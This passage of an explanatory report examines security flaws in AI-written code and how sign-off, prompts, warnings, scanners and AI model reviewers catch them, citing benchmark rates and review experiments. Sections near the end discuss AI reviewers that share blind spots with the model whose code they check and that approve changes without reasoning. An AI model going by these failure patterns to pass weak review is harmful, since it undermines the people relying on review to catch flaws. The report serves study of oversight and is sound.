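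A July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov, of the research organisation The Weather Report, found a higher rate. Kabanov gave 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task targeted. Checkmarx, another company that sells security tools, initiated and paid for the study. The company says Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions.

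*The Weather Report*, Checkmarx's own page on the study, words the result differently, saying that 24% to 36% of the *working* code was secure. The difference matters because reviewers mostly see code that already works. Between 57% and 75% of the working answers still had the flaw on Lagonsin's version, and between 64% and 76% on the company's. Either way, the base rate of flaws on these tasks is well above Veracode's.

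Other researchers have also found high rates. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, whose builders work at the National University of Singapore and at Alibaba, including its cloud security unit and its Qwen model team, the best of six agents produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code on 89% of tasks and secure working code on 25%, so about 72% of its working code was vulnerable. (The Qwen team's own model was one of the six and had helped to write the tests, but it finished in the middle.)

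The lowest current figures come from *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Ruhr University Bochum, generated 380,800 short programs with 32 models and tested each one against an attack. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model family produced more secure working code in its newest version than in its oldest, which contradicts Veracode's claim that security has stalled. The two teams used different tasks, models and ways of detecting flaws, so it is hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor on most of the weaknesses the Bochum team examined closely.

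### Why these tests overstate the risk in ordinary work

All these rates come from tasks that researchers chose because programmers can easily get the security wrong. Veracode picked functions that have both a secure and an insecure solution. One of Kabanov's two benchmarks was SusVibes, whose tasks are all security-sensitive feature requests (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*). The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* started from real vulnerabilities and, for most of its tasks, ranked the candidates by difficulty and took the hardest. The people who wrote the original code had failed every one of those tasks, so a model's poor score does not show that it writes worse code than people do.

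Much ordinary work involves no such decision. Correcting a label, moving a button or adding a test seldom creates a vulnerability, with or without an assistant. If one change in ten involves a decision like those in Veracode's tasks, the model gets 44% of those decisions wrong and the other changes are harmless, the base rate is 4.4%. An approval by the weak reviewer then lowers the risk to about 3.9%.

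The base rate depends on the mix of weaknesses tested as much as on the share of sensitive tasks. Veracode reports pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, but 15% for cross-site scripting (in which an attacker's input runs as code in another user's browser) and 12% for log injection. The base rate would have been about 15% in a test with only SQL injection and cryptography tasks, and about 86% in one with only the other two. Veracode set equal numbers of tasks for each weakness, so its 44% base rate reflects that choice and not how often developers write each kind of code.

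Scans of public projects give a better idea of ordinary work, though scanners miss many flaws and usually wouldn't detect, for example, that anyone can change Ben's profile. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's study of 7,703 GitHub files that their authors had attributed to AI tools. A scanner found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files. Rabbi and colleagues found that 15.4% of the agents' security-related pull requests added at least one scanner warning. Security-related pull requests made up only 2% of the agents' total, and they probably touched sensitive code more often than the rest.

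*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that 4.7% of the problems found in AI-written code concerned security, while most of the rest concerned untidy code. This is a share of problems, not of code changes, so it can't be used as the base rate of changes with a security problem.

A base rate of 5% to 15% for a typical AI-assisted change seems plausible, but nobody has measured it with a method that finds most flaws. A single average would also mislead the person approving changes. A change to the log-in page may well resemble the benchmark tasks, with a base rate of 40% or more, while a change to the help text carries almost no risk. The formula is most useful when a team applies it to each kind of change separately.

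### When a second reviewer misses the same flaws

Many teams respond to a weak review by requiring another. If two reviewers each miss half of the vulnerable changes and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only a quarter. But reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, because some are harder to see than others.

Suppose that half of the vulnerable changes contain a well-known flaw and half contain an unfamiliar one, and that each of two reviewers stops 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Each reviewer alone still stops 50% of vulnerable changes. Together they miss 1% of the well-known flaws and 81% of the unfamiliar ones, which is 41% overall. The table compares this case with two extremes. Each reviewer raises false alarms on 10% of sound changes, independently of the other, and the base rate is 44%.

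| | Vulnerable changes stopped | Risk after approval |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 30% |
| Two reviewers with unrelated misses | 75% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both weak on unfamiliar flaws | 59% | 28% |
| Two reviewers with identical misses | 50% | 33% |

With identical misses, the extra reviewer stops only sound changes, so the vulnerable share of approved code actually rises.

The real loss may be smaller than in this example. If half of the flaws were like the SQL injection in Zurich and half like the unchecked number, two reviewers would stop about 63% of them, compared with 68% if their misses were unrelated. This calculation assumes that reviewers of the same flaw succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong for colleagues who had the same training or who each assume the other has checked.

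The problem may be worse when one instance of a model writes the code and another reviews it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share training data and blind spots, so together they miss nearly as much as either would alone. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but concedes that an agent may fail to flag the flaws it tends to produce. It proposes using models specialised in security for the security review.

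The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* found that even models from different companies tend to fail on the same tasks. All six models failed on 252 of the 450 tasks, and all six succeeded on 19. If their successes had been unrelated, their individual scores imply that all six would have failed on about 107 tasks and would almost never have succeeded on the same one. Using several models still helps, since at least one succeeded on 198 tasks, compared with 113 for the best model alone.

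Log injection is an extreme case. A shop's program might record a failed log-in by writing "Failed login: ana" to a file. An attacker who puts a line break in the name field can add a forged line, such as "Successful login: ben", and mislead whoever investigates later. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that, in all seven model families, almost every working program for this task was insecure.

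These results concern writing code, and a model may recognise a flaw in review that it would have produced itself. Kabanov found that models could often name the right defence when asked directly but still left it out of the code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested review directly, using 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had apparently written. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain could have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment supports using a capable outside model, but most of the planted errors were not security flaws, so it cannot show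 how many vulnerabilities a mixed pair would stop.

### Sign-off as responsibility

Approval also determines who is responsible for the code, and organisations may want that even if approval stops few flaws. The Linux kernel's rule that only a human may sign off an AI-assisted patch mainly serves this purpose. The kernel documentation gives a legal reason for the rule, since the signature concerns licensing, and the rule sets no standard for how well the signer must review the code.

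According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came from a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. They agreed that humans had to be accountable, that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. The project published the policy with Linux 7.0.

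Amazon disputes reports of the best-known company approval rule. In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes the plan to an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement, and in a public statement called reports of new approval requirements false.

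The parties also disagree about what caused the outages. Fortune (2026), again relying on the Financial Times, says that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor and that someone then deleted the reference. Amazon says that only one incident involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does confirm a narrower rule, which it introduced after an earlier incident linked to Kiro, its AI coding tool. The rule makes peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones that serve customers, but does not require a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code.

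### Whether responsibility makes people check

Supporters of such rules can point to several ways a signature might reduce risk. Someone who must sign a patch has a reason to read it and may decide not to submit code they do not understand, which would lower the base rate before any reviewer is involved. If a flaw does appear, the project knows whom to ask to explain and repair it. A senior engineer might also have known that the wiki in Amazon's incident was out of date, the kind of knowledge that an AI tool or a junior colleague may lack.

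The incentive to read carefully depends on how often doing so catches a flaw that skimming would miss. Suppose careful reading raises the detection rate from 0.2 to 0.8. It then stops one extra vulnerable change in about every four reviews if 44% of changes are vulnerable, and in about every 33 if 5% are. If only one in ten missed flaws is ever discovered and traced to the approver, careful reading at the 5% rate saves the approver from blame about once in 330 reviews. A reviewer with a full queue could reasonably decide to skim, even though their name is on the approval.

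Being responsible for the security of code also doesn't give someone the knowledge they need. None of the 44 developers in the Java experiment added the server name check, although they knew the researchers would judge the security of their code. A senior title is not a reliable substitute for that knowledge, since years of experience did not significantly predict success in the Zurich reviews.

Fear of blame may instead make reviewers reject more changes, both vulnerable and sound. If fear leads the weak reviewer to stop 30% of vulnerable changes and 20% of sound ones, the risk after approval falls only from 41.1% to 40.7%, and the team has twice as many false alarms to investigate. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted changes also gives people a reason to hide that they used an assistant.

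Critics add that such rules can protect an organisation at the expense of its staff. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site on Amazon's cloud business, accuses the company of working harder to defend the reputation of its AI tools than that of its engineers. Amazon blames a user error by an engineering team, but it also says that its systems let the error spread further than they should have. Fixing those systems would help regardless of who had approved the change.

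The critics are right that a signature does not lower risk by itself. It lowers risk only if it leads people to submit fewer vulnerable changes or to reject vulnerable changes more often than sound ones. No study described here has compared teams with and without a signature requirement. A signature can still be worth requiring for other reasons, such as licensing or knowing who must repair a flaw.

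Another requirement in the kernel's policy does bear on detection. When an AI assistant finds a nontrivial bug, it must try to build a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug, and then check that its fix works. If it can't, it must say so plainly, because, according to the documentation, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A maintainer can run a reproducer without having to trust the person who signed the patch.

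## What makes sign-off more reliable

A vulnerability gets through sign-off when someone approves insecure code because they believe it is secure. Remedies can make the code more secure, make the belief more accurate, or make part of the decision depend on something other than that person's opinion.

### Writing security into the request

The simplest way to change the code is to ask the assistant for security, which few people in the experiments did unprompted. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, measured how such a request affects whole applications. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each built web applications from 100 descriptions, ranging from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several kinds of user. Each tool built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with a fixed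 paragraph of security requirements added, including prepared statements, strong password hashing, secure cookies and access control.

Andročec ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications.

| | Without the paragraph | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code (total) | 103 | 54 |
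| High-severity findings in outside packages (total) | 198 | 344 |

The paragraph cut findings by 35% (95% confidence interval: 29% to 40%), after adjustment for the tool, programming language and complexity of the application. That makes it worth including, although Claude Code's median building time rose from 180 to 350 seconds.

The last row of the table shows a side effect. The paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages (ready-made code that an application downloads) that each application listed, from about three to more than six. Some of the additions were pointless. In 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. The tools apparently treated some of the requirements as features to build. High-severity warnings per package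 did not increase, so the tools were not installing worse packages.

Three packages accounted for all the high-severity warnings that came from newly added packages. The 12 applications that used only alternatives that do the same jobs had no high-severity package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of a group of riskier packages averaged 5.1. Andročec therefore suggests naming the packages in the request. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tools chose the packages themselves. The paragraph also specified "bcrypt or Argon2" for hashing, which may have led the tools to choose bcrypt, one of the three packages.

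Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit any of these findings. Much of the reduction came from problems that scanners detect easily, such as missing security headers and badly configured cookies. The paragraph also required that users act only on their own data, which would rule out the function that let Ana change Ben's profile. But scanners usually can't detect that flaw, so the number of findings may not show whether a tool met the requirement.

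The benefit may also be smaller in large or existing projects. The paragraph removed about 40% of findings in the simpler applications and 26% to 30% in the more complex ones, though the difference is uncertain. Andročec cites three less encouraging results from other tests. A general reminder helped reasoning models but not others on one benchmark, several prompting methods did not significantly reduce vulnerabilities across five models, and hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem when agents added features to existing projects. A paragraph can influence the choice of cookie settings and hashing method in a new application, but someone has usually already made those choices in an existing project.

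Developers also forget to add such paragraphs. Most current tools can read a file of standing instructions every time they start work. A guide from OpenSSF (2025), an industry group for open-source security, recommends putting security requirements in that file and keeping them short and specific. A developer can also ask the tool to review its code for security, though Copilot fixed only some of its mistakes when Mousavi and colleagues tried this.

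### Telling the developer that security matters

An employer can also ask the developer to make the code secure. In the password study *The AI Tool Can't Make It Any Worse*, 80 freelancers wrote the registration code for a website between February and June 2024. The researchers told half of them to make sure the program stored passwords securely. In each half, they told 20 people to use an AI tool of their choice and let the other 20 decide whether to use one.

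| Instructions | Left passwords readable at first (of 20) | Average security score (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 17 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 | 3.3 |

One sentence about security made a large difference, and the effect persisted when people were told to use AI. Of the 40 people who received the sentence, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely without it, but 32 of the 40 who didn't receive it at first left passwords readable. People evidently misjudge what they would do unprompted, as well as what they have done.

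The researchers then asked the 41 people who had left passwords readable to fix this, and 35 submitted new code. The other six did not, mostly because they believed the passwords were already protected. Several had used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters. It turns the password `lamp42` into `bGFtcDQy`, which looks scrambled, but anyone can reverse it with a free tool and no key. Telling developers to store passwords securely does not help those who think they already have.

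### Warnings and the ability to tell good code from bad

A warning about a particular suggestion should help such people more. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelancers a password storage task under four conditions. In three, the freelancers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5, the outdated hashing method that many reviewers in Zurich missed. The researchers tested security prompts, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from OWASP and NIST.

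All of these interventions improved people's awareness of security. But 32% of those told that the suggestion was insecure still accepted a weak solution and mistakenly considered it secure, and they often said they were confident in it. The size of the warnings' effect depends on how many people would have accepted MD5 without one. *From Preventive to Reactive* cites the experiment as evidence that prompts and warnings reduce the use of insecure AI code. It also proposes that tools make engineers confirm the security requirements before generating sensitive code, but it did not test this.

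Because the altered assistant suggested insecure code, a person who rejected every suggestion would have done well. The experiment therefore cannot show whether warnings help people tell secure code from insecure code or simply make them suspicious of everything. The difference matters to anyone who relies on their approval. If 40 of 100 solutions were secure, for example, a person who rejected everything would reject those 40 too.

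| | Insecure solutions rated secure (of 60) | Secure solutions rated secure (of 40) | Belief gap | Rated-secure code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 48 | 32 | 40 points | 60% |
| People trust everything less | 24 | 16 | 0 | 60% |
| People judge better | 12 | 28 | 0 | 30% |

Both kinds of change remove the belief gap. But when people only become more doubtful, their "secure" ratings are as uninformative as before, and they reject more than half of the good code. To tell which change a warning produces, researchers would need to mix secure and insecure suggestions, include some false warnings among the true ones, and report ratings for each combination. None of the interventions described here has been tested this way.

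A general warning that AI code may be insecure will probably produce the outcome in the second row, since it is equally true of every suggestion. A warning that MD5 is weak, with the reason, could produce the outcome in the third, at least for MD5. But the tool can give that warning only if it detects the flaw, in which case it could often have suggested something better in the first place.

### Highlighting uncertain code, and checklists

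Tools could also mark the parts of the code that most need attention. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 employees of a large technology company repaired three flawed pieces of code from Codex. One had no highlights, one had highlights on the words that the model had given the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the words that earlier programmers had usually changed in the same code.

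| | No highlights | Words the model was unsure of | Words that people had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Highlighted code left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, but people were significantly faster with highlights based on human edits than with highlights based on the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty highlights often marked correct words such as `class` and `if` and missed obvious errors. The edit-based highlights relied on repairs people had already made to exactly this code, and an ordinary tool would not have that data.

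Even those highlights could mislead. In one task they marked a single unwanted "0". Deleting it made the program pass all its tests, but the program still failed in one unusual case the tests did not cover. None of the tasks concerned security, where attackers often exploit unusual cases.

A model's uncertainty is an especially poor guide to vulnerabilities. Programmers have joined strings into SQL queries so often that a model may assign a high probability to every word in such a query, even though the practice can allow SQL injection. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) compared models' confidence with the results of security tests on 36,000 pieces of code. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, confidence calculated from word probabilities exceeded the share of secure code by about 80 percentage points. When the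 researchers instead asked each model how likely its code was to be secure, the gap was about 46 points for GPT-4o-mini and 24 for Gemini.

The second pair of figures somewhat overstates the problem, because the models were told to assume that the code worked, while Siddiq and colleagues counted code that did not work as insecure. The models are also old or small by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may judge their own code better. Still, a tool that highlighted only the code these models doubted would have left most of the insecure code unmarked, and a developer could easily take the lack of a mark as reassurance.

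Checklists have a different weakness, because people may not use them. In the Zurich study, adding a checklist to a plain security instruction had no detectable benefit, and Braz and colleagues report that a few people read the list only after finishing the review or ignored it. They also cite earlier studies in which checklists did help reviewers find more problems, so a tool that made people answer each item might work better than a list beside the code. Until someone tests that, the plain instruction takes less effort and is better supported by evidence.

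### Scanners that can block a merge

An automated merge condition does not depend on the author's confidence in the code. The project runs a scanner on every pull request and blocks merging while certain warnings remain. If the scanner flags an SQL query built by joining strings, the author has to deal with it even if they are certain it is secure.

Such a rule protects only against flaws that the scanner can find, so it would probably still let through the function that changes Ben's profile.

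The team also has to decide which warnings should block a merge. All 400 of Andročec's applications had at least three findings, so a rule allowing none would have blocked them all. A rule based on total high-severity warnings would have penalized the applications built with the security paragraph more, because they had more packages. Separate rules for the team's own code and for packages would avoid this, though someone would still have to deal with the package warnings.

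Strict rules also create pressure for exceptions. Andročec cites research which found that false alarms are the main reason developers do not adopt such scanners. If the developer who wrote the code can dismiss a warning as a false alarm, the decision again depends on that developer's opinion. Requiring another person to confirm each dismissal would limit this but add review work.

How a security measure is designed seems to matter a good deal. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (2023) found that all of GitHub's security interventions had a significant positive effect, but that the effects varied greatly in size.

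### Security reviewers and safe defaults

In an independent security review, someone who did not write the code checks only whether it is secure. If such a review had been planned, the Zurich reviewer who left weak hashing to a separate security assessment would have been right to do so. None of the experiments described here compared projects with and without an independent review. The closest evidence is that the Zurich reviewers did much better when told to look for security problems. An independent reviewer always has that instruction, and could also work without seeing the author's rank or opinion of the code.

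Specialists are expensive, so teams usually send them only the changes that look sensitive, but sensitive changes are hard to identify. For *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) spent about six months labelling the code that performs security functions in nine large Java systems. They found that 183,395 of the 2.1 million lines did so. These lines made up well over a third of the server code for Signal, a messaging service, and less than 1% of Apache Hudi, a system for managing large datasets. Access control in particular was often scattered across many files. A rule that alerts the specialist only when someone edits the log-in folder or calls a well-known security library would therefore miss many of the relevant changes.

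Safe defaults protect code even when developers don't notice a risk. In the Java experiment, the automatic signature check protected almost every connection, while nobody added the name check that Java leaves to the developer. A warning or a training course is unlikely to do as well. However, changing a default can break existing programs, and the team that needs the change has to rely on the library's maintainers to make it.

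Defaults work best for problems that are the same everywhere. Hermann and colleagues found that standard functions such as encryption were more likely to come from outside libraries, while projects wrote most of their security code themselves. A rule that Ana may edit her own profile but not Ben's depends on the application, so no library can supply it by default. A framework could refuse every request until the developer states who may make it. The developer would then have to think about the question, but could still get the answer wrong.

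### How many faults model reviewers catch

A model can also review every change, however many an agent produces. Two measurements from late 2026 give an idea of how well this works, though both cover faults in general rather than vulnerabilities specifically.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed an ordinary set of tests, but after stricter tests and a recheck, the researchers counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the project, run commands and write their own tests, and the researchers varied a setting that controls how much work a model does before answering. The last column of the table applies the formula for approvals to these counts, giving the number by which an approval multiplies the odds that a change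 is wrong.

| Model and effort | Wrong changes stopped (of 55) | Correct changes stopped (of 35) | Cost per review | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 | 2 | $0.044 | 0.71 |
| Opus, high | 30 | 2 | $0.120 | 0.48 |
| Sonnet, low | 19 | 2 | $0.023 | 0.69 |
| Sonnet, high | 28 | 3 | $0.047 | 0.54 |
| Haiku, low | 12 | 2 | $0.002 | 0.83 |
| Haiku, high | 27 | 4 | $0.008 | 0.57 |

At best, an approval costs 12 cents and roughly halves the odds that a change is wrong. If one in six changes is wrong before review, about one in 11 of those that Opus approves at high effort is still wrong.

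The true detection rates may be somewhat better, because accepting some of the 55 wrong changes may have been reasonable. A model that examined them classified 32 as cases where the original request may not have called for what the stricter test checks. The rates for security flaws may be better or worse, because the reviewers had instructions not to reject a change over security remarks.

At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 changes without using its thinking steps, and six of those approvals were wrong. Every review that skipped these steps ended in approval. A team that sees only the verdict cannot tell such an approval from a careful one. Running the review again may not help, since Opus reached the same verdict in all 20 reviews that Shen and colleagues repeated at high effort.

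*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 tasks built from real bugs in 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found only later. Claude Opus 5, the best AI reviewer, identified 80% of the bugs caught before merging and 64% of those found later in its five most important comments. Overall, it identified 72%, compared with 48% for Opus 4.6, a model from about five months earlier.

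The original human reviewers caught half of the bugs and Opus 5 caught 64% of the rest, so together they would have caught 82%. This assumes that the reviewers would have found the same bugs with the model's comments available, and that someone would have acted on every correct comment. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them described the known bug. The others may have been useful or wrong, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

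The models did worse on large changes and on bugs that cannot be seen from the changed lines alone. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two of a company's private code collections, where such bugs were more common. A missing check on who owns a profile may well be that kind of bug, because the reviewer has to know the project's ownership rules to notice it. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which a model relied on a misleading description of the change.

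### Trusting the machine's approval

A model's approval, like a passing test, can mislead developers into concluding that the code has no problems, even if the review didn't check for security problems. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals makes this mistake easier to make, because the approval then satisfies the merge rule just as a colleague's would.

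Whether a model helps depends on how people react to it. Suppose a human reviewer alone stops 50% of vulnerable changes. A model that stops 30% joins the review, and its misses are unrelated to the human's. If the human reads as carefully as before, together they stop

1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 65%

If the human relaxes and now stops only 20%, together they stop

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

The team would then have been safer without the model. With these numbers, that happens once the human's own detection rate falls below about 29%. If the human and the model tend to miss the same flaws, an even smaller drop in the human's detection rate is enough.

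Nobody has measured how far human detection of vulnerabilities falls. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The experts found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident, so they did not show unearned confidence. The reviews did influence where they looked, however, and a person who follows a model's comments around the code will spend less time on the parts without comments.

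One simple precaution is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's. The model can then add to what they found without directing their search, though they lose any time they might have saved by reading its comments first. A team can also plant known flaws in a few test changes and count how many of them its reviewers reject with and without the model. The test should include some sound changes as well, or a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.
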